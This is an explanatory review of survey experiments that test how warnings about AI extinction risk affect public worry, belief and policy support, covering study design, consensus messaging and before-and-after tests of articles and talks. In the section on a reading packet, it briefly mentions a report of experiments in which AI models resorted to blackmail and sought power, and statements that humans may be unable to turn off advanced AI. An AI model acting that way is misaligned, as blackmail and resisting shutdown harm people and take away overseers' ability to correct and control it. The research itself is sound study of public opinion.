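# Survey experiments on who warns about AI risk and what the warnings say

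## What a survey experiment on AI warnings can show

In survey experiments on AI warnings, researchers randomly assign people to see different messages about the dangers of artificial intelligence, then compare their answers. Political scientists have used the method for decades. Most of the work on AI followed 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a sentence that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* quotes the sentence.

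An extinction warning is a message that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Anyone who wants to pass one on has to choose a messenger, such as a computer scientist, a reporter or the head of an AI company. They also have to choose a frame, meaning the aspects of AI that the message stresses, such as extinction, lost jobs or harm to children. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a forum post by a climate communicator, describes the people now explaining AI risk to the public as largely guessing about whether these choices matter.

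In July and August 2026, the message-testing firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, and published the results as *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, participants turn a knob up or down as they hear a message. The firm learns which passages people like, but people can like a passage without changing their minds.

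One way to measure a warning's effect is to ask readers whether it changed their views. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, participants spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks and then reported whether their concern had grown. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a methods guide for social scientists, warns that answers to such questions may be neither accurate nor truthful. People are poor judges of what influenced them, and someone who has just read a series of warnings can tell which answer the researcher would welcome.

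### Random assignment

Suppose a researcher recruits 800 people and a computer splits them at random into two groups of 400. One group reads a short warning that AI could cause human extinction. The other, the control group, reads an article of the same length about software that sorts photographs. Everyone then rates their worry about AI from 0 to 100. In this invented example, the first group averages 55 and the control group averages 50.

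Before they read anything, the two groups differed only by luck. Each contained roughly as many pessimists, engineers and recent viewers of films about killer robots as the other. The gap of 5 points therefore comes from the text, from the luck of the draw, or from both, and the researcher can calculate how large a gap luck tends to produce. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points (a measure of how widely they scatter around the average), the standard error of the difference is

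$$\sqrt{\frac{25^2}{400}+\frac{25^2}{400}}\approx 1.8 \text{ points.}$$

The usual 95 percent margin of error is about twice the standard error, or 3.5 points, so the researcher would report an effect of 5 points, give or take 3.5. That effect is an average over the group. Every reader may have moved by 5 points, or one in ten may have moved by 50 while the rest did not change, and the researcher cannot tell which from the two averages alone.

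The margin depends heavily on the number of people. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested short texts about AI's environmental effects on American adults. They calculated that they needed 394 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is 5 points in the invented example. Detecting an effect half that size would have taken about four times as many people. With 100 people per group, the margin in the invented example widens to 7 points, and a researcher would usually miss a true effect of 5 points. A result of "no significant difference" in a small study is therefore weak evidence that a message does nothing.

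The result also depends on what the control group reads. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that randomly assigned AI experts one of four readings. The control group read a magazine article about AI that left out existential risk, so a comparison with that group separates the effect of the warning from the effect of thinking about AI for a few minutes. Brodeur and colleagues gave their control group no text, so their comparison doesn't separate the two. A before-and-after test, in which researchers question the same people twice, often has no control group. Any change in the answers then mixes the effect of the message with the effect of answering the questions a second time.

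Random assignment doesn't remove the effects of warnings that participants heard before the study. If people in both groups heard the same warning long before, it has already affected both, and the difference between them is smaller. EGAP calls this problem pretreatment. An experiment run in 2026 mostly measures the effect of one more warning on people who have already heard several.

### Separating the messenger from the content

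If one group reads a professor's warning about extinction and another reads an executive's warning about jobs, a difference between the groups could come from the speaker or the subject. A two-by-two design separates these effects by pairing each speaker with each subject and randomly assigning people to one of the four resulting groups. The table gives invented averages for worry about AI, with 400 people in each group.

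| | Extinction | Job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | 58 | 56 |
| Executive | 50 | 54 |

To find the effect of the messenger, the researcher averages across each row: 57 for the professor and 52 for the executive, a difference of 5 points. Averaging down the columns gives 54 for extinction and 55 for job loss, so content seems to matter little on average. In the individual cells, the extinction warning produces 2 points more worry than the job warning when it comes from the professor, but 4 points less when it comes from the executive. The 6-point gap between those two differences is the estimate used to judge whether the best content depends on who is speaking. This estimate is less precise than the averaged effects. With the same spread of answers as before, its margin of error is about 5 points, compared with about 2.5 for each averaged effect.

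Brodeur and colleagues used this layout, combining good or bad news about AI and the environment with a scientist or a journalist as the messenger, plus the control group. The scientist and journalist versions are nearly identical. Both bad-news texts make the same comparison between AI's possible electricity use and Ireland's, but one attributes its figures to a scientist's analysis and the other to a news article. The good-news and bad-news versions differ much more. The good news is about energy savings in buildings, while the bad news is about AI technologies in general and mentions ChatGPT, a mismatch that Brodeur and colleagues raise when interpreting their results. Readers may therefore be responding to the technology as well as the tone.

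Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) controlled content more closely in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They described each of two technologies, language models and recommendation systems, in two styles, one of which attributes human qualities to machines. For each technology, they started from the same published articles and edited only the wording, so models that "behave in ways" in one version "exhibit patterns" in the other.

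Few experiments on AI warnings can change a warning's subject and keep the rest of its wording the same, because a warning about extinction and a warning about jobs have to make different claims. A researcher can change the messenger by swapping a few words but has to rewrite the passage to change the content. If content then has the larger effect, part of the reason may be that participants saw a larger change. A job title in a line of text is also a weak substitute for a messenger whose face, voice and record the audience knows.

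### Five kinds of outcome

Studies of AI warnings measure at least five kinds of outcome, including worry, and a message can change one without changing the others.

Perceived likelihood is how probable a person thinks an outcome is. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured this by asking people at a Harvard talk how probable it was that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. Concern is how much the outcome worries a person. Two people can both put the chance of disaster at 10 percent but differ in how much it worries them.

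Policy support is agreement that someone, usually a government, should act. Brodeur and colleagues asked whether AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation, on a scale from −100 to 100. Such support may not reflect concern about AI, since people can worry about AI but oppose regulation because they distrust regulators, or support it without worrying because they favor regulation in general.

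Willingness to act is whether people say they would sign a petition, donate, contact a politician or protest. Social Change Lab, a British research group, measured this outcome in a March 2026 trial. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that 3,467 British adults took part and read about different harms from AI. The fifth outcome is actual behavior, which takes some effort or money, unlike stating an intention. Few studies of AI warnings have recorded it. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal for message tests, lists intentions separately from tangible actions such as signing a petition.

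Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, show how widely stated intentions can differ from actions. They had chatbots talk with British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Afterwards, participants could say whether they wanted to sign. Those who did could then go to a separate website, enter their full name and email address, agree to receive updates, and click to sign. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they finished every step.

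They also asked participants how much they supported each petition, and the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first study, the correlation between the two effects across 15 versions of the conversation was 0.05, though 15 versions are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The other study's result is harder to dismiss. Of eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue ranked at or near the top for changing opinions but last for producing signatures. These conversations were about other causes, and a printed warning about AI may work differently. Still, researchers who have measured only concern should be cautious about predicting how many people will act.

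Climate researchers have begun to measure several outcomes in one experiment. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave American parents either a factual climate report or one of two AI-written letters from the future. They then measured the parents' empathic concern for future generations, support for climate policy and donations to an environmental charity.

### Plans, panels and guesses

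Testing many outcomes makes a false positive likely. If a message has no effect on any of 20 unrelated outcomes, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will still pass the conventional test of significance. Preregistration limits researchers' freedom to choose among outcomes after seeing the results. FORRT's *Preregistration* defines it as publishing the research questions, design and analysis before anyone has collected or examined the data, typically in a time-stamped document held by an independent party. Readers can then separate the tests the researchers planned from the patterns they noticed later. Brodeur and colleagues, for example, preregistered five pairs of main predictions, all about good and bad news, and listed their hypotheses about the messenger as secondary.

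Participants usually come from opt-in panels, pools of volunteers who take surveys for small payments. Brodeur and colleagues and Hou and colleagues both used one such panel, Prolific. Because these volunteers are not a random sample of the population, the American Association for Public Opinion Research calls it misleading to report a margin of sampling error for them, as Langer (2026) reminded its members in *Opt-in Online Research*. An experiment can still report a margin of error for its effect on the volunteers, because assigning them to groups at random works as well as it would with any other sample. The effect may differ in the wider public if other people respond to the message differently from panel members.

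Some panel members do not read the text at all, and attention checks are questions meant to catch them. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, asked people whether they used Fizzypress, a social network that does not exist, and whether they had visited the International Space Station. Inattention makes the measured effect smaller. If a fifth of participants skip the text, a true effect of 5 points among readers shows up as 4.

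Removing participants who fail a comprehension check after reading can make the groups less comparable, because more people may fail after one text than after another. Hou and colleagues dropped anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. That removed 63 of the 400 people who had read about language models and 19 of the 400 who had read about recommendation systems, so the remaining groups may differ in more than what they read.

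Attentive participants, by contrast, may guess what the researchers hope to find and change their answers to oblige them, which is called a demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson's *Demand effects in survey experiments* (2019) looked for such effects in replications of five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) judge from the existing evidence that their potential impact is limited. But *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, raises the possibility that participants don't oblige researchers because they are barely following the survey.

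The risk that respondents guess the purpose of the study and adjust their answers also depends on the design. Someone who answers a question about extinction, reads a warning about extinction and then answers the same question again will almost certainly guess what is being tested. When two groups read different warnings, both can make much the same guess, so most of the distortion cancels when their answers are compared.

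### Why climate research is the comparison

Experiments on AI warnings are few and recent, so readers need to compare their results with the effects messages normally have on other topics. Climate change is the nearest case. Scientists warned of the danger before most people could see it, its worst effects lie in the future, and industries and political parties have contested both the evidence and the remedies. Researchers have also spent some twenty years testing ways to talk about it, varying frames, messengers and statements of expert agreement. One review of the wider literature on changing environmental behavior, cited by Brodeur and colleagues, covers more than 430 primary studies.

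The comparison with climate change has limits. A University of Waterloo project that applies climate communication to existential risk from AI notes that AI is moving much faster and has no institution like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science for governments. AI experts also disagree about the danger itself, so campaigners can't truthfully claim a consensus about extinction like the one among climate specialists, nearly all of whom agree that humans are warming the planet.

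## How people respond to expert statements about extinction

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published the best-known warning about AI, a single sentence saying that preventing extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as ..." The experts who signed it did not claim that most of their colleagues agreed. More than 300 people had signed by the time Fortune (2023) reported on it that day, including professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the most prominent signatories, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI; and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The leaders of Meta did not sign.

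In the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organizers say they wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures were worried. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, also wanted to reach the public, which he told ABC "deserves to know what the stakes are" (*Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority*). The statement is a single sentence with no probability, date, mechanism or policy, which probably helped people with quite different views to sign it.

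### Who agreed, and why others did not

Three days later, on June 2 and 3, the American think tank Rethink Priorities showed the sentence to members of the Prolific panel and collected usable answers from 2,407 adults. It then used a statistical model to adjust the answers to match the US population by age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. It estimated that 59 percent of American adults agreed with the sentence, 26 percent disagreed and 12 percent were neutral. Asking about support instead of agreement produced similar results, with 58 percent in favor and 22 percent opposed.

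The same people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15 percent and the mean was 26 percent, but the most common answer was around 1 percent, and 13 percent of people put the chance at zero. In its previous survey, Rethink Priorities had offered verbal options instead of asking for a percentage, and an estimated 66 percent of Americans had called extinction "not at all likely." Public opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in a few weeks, so the form of the question probably explains most of the gap. Anyone who quotes a single public estimate of extinction risk should say how the pollster asked for it.

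Rethink Priorities asked about worry in the same way before and after the statement appeared, and worry barely rose. An estimated 71 percent of adults in April and 68 percent in June worried about AI "only a little bit" or less in their daily lives. If you picked one person at random from each month, the chance that the June person was more worried was 52 percent, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Even a large rise would have been hard to attribute to the statement, because much other AI news came out between the surveys.

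In a follow-up, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 new Prolific members whether they agreed and why. About 31 percent disagreed, and the researchers sorted those 342 answers by theme, allowing more than one theme per answer.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
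| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

These percentages are of a minority of respondents, so the 23.4 percent who denied that AI would cause extinction were about 80 people, or 7 percent of everyone surveyed. Others may have thought the same without giving it as their reason.

Many of the people in the largest group objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Others brought up climate change, which the statement leaves out. Among people who disagreed, 43.3 percent of younger people and 27.8 percent of older people said that other problems mattered more. Someone who rejects the comparison may still want governments to reduce the risk from AI, so the comparison could reduce agreement with a campaign's message without making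 people less concerned. Some people answered that AI was not yet a threat, and many of them treated the weakness of current systems as reason enough to do nothing. Rethink Priorities suggests that communicators may need to argue that preparations have to begin well in advance.

Both suggestions depend on people's explanations being accurate. Rethink Priorities warns that respondents may not know why they disagreed and may have given a reason only because they were asked for one. If so, respondents shown a version of the sentence that doesn't mention nuclear war might raise a different objection instead. Showing the two versions to randomly chosen groups would test this, and Rethink Priorities recommended experiments of this kind in 2023.

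### Agreement is not persuasion

The 59 percent figure doesn't show how many people the statement persuaded, if any. A poll of this kind records people's views only after they have read the statement, so it can't show what they would have thought without it.

An audience may already agree with a statement about AI risk before a talk on it begins. At the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied, 89 people completed surveys both before and after. Beforehand, 93 percent of them agreed that reducing existential risk from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96 percent did. A survey taken only at the end would have made the talk seem much more persuasive than it was.

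The other case is the superintelligence statement of October 2025. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. When the news broke on October 22, Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI labs* that the public generally agreed with the statement. The figures came from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 64 percent thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. But the institute finished the survey on October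 5, more than two weeks before the news reports, so the respondents agreed with the position without having seen the statement.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to see either statement, so it is unknown whether the statements changed anyone's mind. The indirect evidence is thin. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that the 2023 statement won attention but little lasting interest. They cite search-engine data showing very few searches for "AI extinction" at any time since, and almost none for "AI regulation" until stories about AI and suicide appeared in August 2025. They favor campaigns about nearer harms, and search data can't settle whether the statement had a lasting effect. People can become more worried without searching for anything, and nobody knows how many searches there would have been without the statement.

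Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles on catastrophic risk from AI. All three increased support for a federal regulator. But the articles were longer than the 2023 statement and explained how a disaster might happen, while the statement contains only a conclusion and a list of names.

The closest thing to a test of expert authority alone is AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, a poll its organizers call small and scrappy. About 500 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. One was a dummy argument about AI's contribution to music production. Across the real arguments, 65 percent of people kept their estimate, 20 percent raised it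 and 15 percent lowered it. The argument from expert opinion did worst, behind the dummy argument.

A reader of the post offered a good explanation of why the expert argument could lower people's estimates of the risk. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) gives the text of that argument, which puts the median estimate in various expert groups at about 0.4 to 5 percent. People in the poll started with a median of 11 percent and a mean of 24 percent. Most of them therefore learned that experts were less pessimistic than they were, and a sensible person who trusts experts would then lower their estimate. With eleven arguments and 500 people, each argument had only about 45 readers, too few to rank the arguments reliably. But the explanation would hold in a larger study too, as long as the public's initial estimates are higher than the experts'.

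### The gateway belief model

Unlike an open letter, a consensus message gives the share of experts who agree on a claim. The standard example is that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Readers of a letter with 300 signatures can't tell whether the signers are most of a field or a small part of it.

The leading account of how such messages work is the gateway belief model, developed by the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues, who reported an experimental test of it in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*. Most people underestimate how far climate scientists agree. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites recent data from six European countries, where average guesses ranged from 65 percent in the United Kingdom to 71 percent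 in Ireland. According to the model, the message raises people's estimates of agreement, which makes them more likely to believe that climate change is real and caused by humans, and more worried about it. Belief and worry then increase their support for public action. People generally get from agreement to belief by a shortcut, which *The gateway (mis)belief model* sums up as "consensus implies correctness."

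Researchers who test the model often report an indirect effect, meaning the part of a message's influence that passes through perceived agreement. In the simplest version, they multiply two numbers:

$$\text{indirect effect} = a \times b$$

Here *a* is how much the message raises perceived agreement, and *b* is how much worry differs between people whose perceptions of agreement differ by one point. If a message raises perceived agreement by 15 points, and each point goes with 0.1 points more worry on a scale from 0 to 100, the indirect effect on worry is 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 points.

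The evidence for *a* is stronger than the evidence for *b*. Researchers assign the message at random, so *a* is an experimental result. They don't randomly assign how much agreement people perceive, so *b* is a correlation, usually adjusted for other differences between people. People who think scientists agree may also trust scientists more, and may worry because of that trust. A study can therefore find an indirect effect on policy support even when people who read the message support the policy no more, on average, than people who didn't.

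The largest international test found a similar result. Većkalov and colleagues randomly assigned 10,527 people in 27 countries to a control message, the classic 97 percent message, or an updated version adding that 88 percent of climate experts regard climate change as a crisis. The table shows the effects of the classic message in standard deviations and in points on a 0-to-100 scale, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier invented example.

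| Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) | Equivalent in points |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 12 |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Worry | 0.05 | 1 |
| Support for public action | No direct effect | – |

The margin of error for the effect on worry runs from slightly below zero to 0.10, so the message may not have increased worry at all. The updated message did no better than the classic one, which suggests that a stronger claim of expert alarm may not produce a stronger response. However, participants may have seen the 88 percent figure as a weaker consensus than the 97 percent one.

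Earlier research found much the same pattern. Većkalov and colleagues summarize two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. The pooled effect was 0.56 standard deviations on perceived agreement and around 0.1 on belief and worry. One of the two covered climate messages in general and found no effect on support for public action. The 27-country sample was also far from representative, since 68 percent of participants had a university degree and a third were students. However, the messages worked better on people who were less familiar with them, who trusted climate scientists less or who leaned to the right. Critics had worried that the messages would backfire in those groups.

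The large effect on perceived agreement is hard to interpret because someone who reads "97 percent" and is asked a minute later what percentage of scientists agree may simply repeat the number. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* addressed this objection and concluded that the messages do correct misperceptions. Researchers have also begun to test the messages outside online surveys. For *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026), research assistants read a script to 158 Americans on their doorsteps, and beliefs shifted there too. However, 158 people is a small sample for measuring effects as slight as those in the 27 countries.

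### Applying the model to AI

Researchers at the University of Maryland, Texas Tech and Stony Brook tested hopeful messages about scientific consensus on AI in two preregistered experiments, reported in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026). The messages led people to perceive more agreement among scientists, and this perception was associated with more favorable beliefs about AI and more hope. Through these beliefs and this hope, the messages increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness of it.

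The path through beliefs was stronger among people who doubted that scientists could work together effectively, while the path through hope was stronger among people with more confidence that they could. The researchers call this confidence collective scientific efficacy.

These experiments make it plausible that expert agreement can influence opinion about AI as well as about climate, but they are weaker evidence about extinction warnings. Their effects on support are indirect, so they have the limits that come from relying on *b*. The emotion in the chain was hope, whereas a warning would have to work through worry. The goal was also different, because people who favor more AI research have not been asked to accept any restriction or give anything up.

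*Learning from and about scientists* (2024), a survey experiment with 2,545 Americans, proposes that a consensus message teaches people about climate scientists as well as about the climate. An extinction warning from AI researchers could likewise affect how people see those researchers. Some readers will see honesty in scientists who warn about their own field, while others will wonder why those scientists are still building the technology.

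### What AI experts agree on

No accurate message about extinction can report as much agreement as the 97 percent message, because AI experts disagree widely. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. Severin Field cites both estimates in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a January 2025 survey of 111 AI experts.

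Before giving the experts anything to read, Field asked how far they agreed with nine claims. About 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Because these figures total 120 percent, at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both claims. The claims are compatible, but a campaigner who quoted only the 77 percent would hide this overlap. Field also found that 42 percent thought artificial general intelligence, defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about.

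Opinion also varied by profession. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, so average concern would have been higher in a sample with more of them.

For a campaigner who wanted to write an accurate consensus message from the available surveys, the most impressive version would be "77 percent of AI experts agree that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks." The number is correct, but "AI experts" suggests a broader group than the one that answered. Field invited 1,090 people and about 10 percent replied, so the 77 percent amounts to roughly 85 people, and those who cared about the subject may have been more likely to answer. The claim also covers catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, and it concerns what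 researchers should care about rather than how likely a catastrophe is.

A message about likelihood could draw on the much larger surveys by AI Impacts, which question thousands of researchers. Field reports that roughly 40 percent of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10 percent chance. That figure is alarming to people who already worry about AI, but those who treat consensus as a sign of correctness may take it to mean that most experts think the danger is smaller. Stating the median instead would repeat the problem from the AI Impacts poll, in which many people began with a higher number than the experts'. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviews research with a similar result, in which American voters rated large-scale risks from AI as both more likely and more serious than AI experts did.

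The gateway belief model applies only if the public underestimates expert agreement. Polls show that people do underestimate agreement among climate scientists. For AI extinction, campaigners would need to know what share of AI researchers people think are seriously worried before publishing the true figure. For example, a true figure of 40 percent could increase concern if people usually guess 20 percent, but reduce it if they usually guess 60 percent.

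Opponents would also reply to expert warnings. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change and GM* reviews earlier experiments in which people perceived less agreement on climate after reading claims from sceptical organizations or news reports that gave sceptics too much space. Those materials gave a misleading impression of dissent, but experts do disagree about AI extinction, so a journalist who quotes a prominent doubter is reporting accurately. The first round of the AI Impacts poll gives some indication of how replies might affect people. It showed counterarguments beneath each argument, and of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate of the danger and 7 raised it.

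The message that best fits the evidence is probably something like "Most AI experts in a small 2025 survey said that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, though they disagreed about how serious those risks are." This is accurate but much less striking than the 2023 sentence. It would also go out of date quickly. Field warns that experts' views shift so fast that results from a few years earlier may no longer hold, and the answers in this survey are already almost two years old. Even if the message worked as well as the 97 percent message did in the 27 countries, it would raise worry by about 1 point on a 100-point scale.

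## Before-and-after tests of articles, reading packets and talks

Articles, videos and talks have more room than a sentence about expert agreement to explain how AI could cause a disaster. Three research teams have questioned the same people before and after one of these longer warnings. Two of the teams asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something close to it, and in both studies the average answer rose by 6 or 7 percentage points in a single session. Neither study had a control group, so part of the rise may have other causes. None of the three teams questioned people again later.

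### News articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group that wants the public to know more about threats to human survival, ran the earliest of these tests. Alexia Georgiadis wrote the paper on them, and Otto (2023) gives the main results in *Paper Summary*. The Observatory recruited 500 American and Dutch members of Prolific for ten surveys of 50 people each, and showed each group a different news item. The American surveys took place in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. They used videos featuring Elon Musk, the YouTuber PewDiePie and the physicist Stephen Hawking, and articles from CNBC, Salon, Vox and the Washington Post. The other three items were Dutch newspaper articles.

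Participants first listed three events that could cause human extinction within the next century, from most to least probable, and estimated the percent chance that AI would do so. Then they read or watched the item and answered both questions again. The Observatory counted people as more aware if they moved AI up their list or added it for the first time. By that measure, awareness rose in 40 percent of participants on average, and in 26 to 64 percent depending on the item. The average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Support for military involvement in AI development didn't rise with awareness.

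The list is a weak measure of belief. People had to name possible causes of extinction just after watching a video about AI and extinction. Some will have named AI because the video persuaded them, others because it was fresh in their minds or because they guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The Observatory counted all of them as more aware.

It also grouped people who moved AI down their list with those who hadn't changed. Vasco Grilo, a reader of the summary, objected to similar scoring of the percentage estimates, which treated a fall as no effect and a tiny rise the same as a huge one. Otto replied that the full paper also compares average estimates. Those averages include the people whose estimates fell, so the 6.8-point rise is better evidence than the share whose awareness rose.

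In the first round, the CNN segment about Hawking did especially well and the Washington Post article did poorly. Geoffrey Miller, another reader, suggested that Hawking's scientific reputation explained the segment's success. Jakub Kraus pointed out that the CNBC article was also mostly about Hawking, yet its results were unremarkable. He added that most of the CNN segment is an interview with the filmmaker and author James Barrat, whom he found an excellent speaker. The surveys can't show who was right, because the two items differ in speaker, medium and content. The Observatory's finding that videos beat articles by an average of 4.8 points has the same problem. It compares three videos with seven articles, so one unusually good video could account for much of the difference.

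In April 2023, the Observatory tested seven more items on new groups of 50 Americans and also asked them to rate their concern from 0 to 10. The table gives the results of this follow-up, some of which are approximate.

| Item | Awareness rose | Change in estimated chance of extinction | Change in concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on stopping AI from going rogue | 52% | +8 points | +1.5 |
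| CNN, with Stuart Russell | 48% | +9 points | +1.5 |
| CNBC, with Gary Marcus | 48% | +9 points | +1.3 |
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | +11 points | +1.3 |
| Time, by Barten and Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | +4 points | +1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | +4 points | +0.9 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | +8 points | +0.7 |

The Economist did best on awareness, and Yudkowsky's article did best on estimated risk. The Fox News video came last on concern but matched The Economist on estimated risk.

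With 50 people per item, 52 percent is 26 people and 48 percent is 24, so The Economist beat CNN by two people. The margin of error for the difference between those groups is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.52\times 0.48}{50}+\frac{0.48\times 0.52}{50}}\approx 0.20,$$

or 20 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points, the Observatory would have needed about 2,450 people per item.

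The best and worst items in this round were 22 points apart, which is close to the average gap of about 19 points that chance would produce among seven groups this small if all the items worked equally well. In the first round, the gap among ten groups was 38 points, and chance would have produced about 21. Some of those items probably worked better than others, unless the groups differed from the start, as the American and Dutch groups may have. But the results don't show how the items in the middle rank.

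The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive. More than 80 percent of participants who saw an item from The Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time expressed some trust in that outlet, compared with about 58 percent for Fox News. But the items' messages also differed. The Fox News video was titled "White House responds to concerns about AI development," which sounds more like a report on the government than a case that AI could end humanity.

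The participants in these tests had also heard much less about the danger than people have today. In December 2022, 7 percent of Americans in the sample listed AI as a possible cause of extinction before they saw any of the material. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeated the question since, and the share reached 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in 2026. The Observatory cautions that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that the 34 percent means little by itself. If the trend is real, the same articles would probably lead fewer people to add AI to their lists now, because many more already connect it with extinction.

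### A packet on catastrophic risks

Hou and colleagues, most of them at New York University, mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. To check that a single reading session could change people's views, they also gave 100 of their 900 participants a packet of warnings called "Doomsday." It contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety overview of catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and an Anthropic report on experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail. The study's packets were seven or eight pages long, and its participants had no background in computer science. Of the 100 people given the warnings, 97 passed the comprehension check.

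Hou and colleagues judged the results with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the observed answers are if the packet changed people's views than if it did not. They treated a factor above 3 as moderate evidence of a change, above 10 as strong evidence, and below one third as evidence of little or no change. They considered factors between one third and 3 inconclusive.

Readers of the warnings took a darker view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor 147,324) and lost some confidence that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor 37). The first Bayes factor indicates very strong evidence of a change, but the change itself was moderate. The average answer fell by 0.40 on a five-point scale, a tenth of the scale's range. Confidence in testing fell by 0.32.

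The evidence favored little or no change in how much responsibility people assigned to users and developers for harm done with AI, and in a combined measure of whether AI would replace human workers. The evidence was inconclusive for the other outcomes, including fear of losing control of AI.

Surprisingly, people's agreement with statements about the danger of losing control fell slightly, if anything, after they read about AI systems that seek power and blackmail their users. This is probably because Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after the reading to avoid repetition, and the later ones were harder to accept. One of the earlier statements was that AI can influence people's opinions and decisions, which few people would dispute, while one of the later ones was that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI.

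For comparison, the other groups read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products, and answered the same questions. All changes in the table are on five-point scales.

| Outcome | Change after the warnings | Change after the four neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
| Positive view of AI's effect on society | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
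| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Agreement that humans could lose control | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

Agreement that humans could lose control fell after every packet, but it fell least among people who read the warnings. The warnings therefore probably increased fear of losing control, although the before-and-after scores don't show it. The effect on worry is about 0.2 points higher than those scores suggest when the comparison is people who read about language models, and about 0.4 points higher when it is all the neutral groups together. The size of the increase is uncertain because it depends so much on which neutral text is used for comparison.

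The comparison with the neutral groups also strengthens the other two results. Hou and colleagues used new questions to measure confidence in safety testing too, but it rose after the neutral packets, so the new questions can't explain why it fell after the warnings. The warnings lowered both confidence in testing and views of AI's effect on society by about half a point, or an eighth of the scale, relative to the neutral groups.

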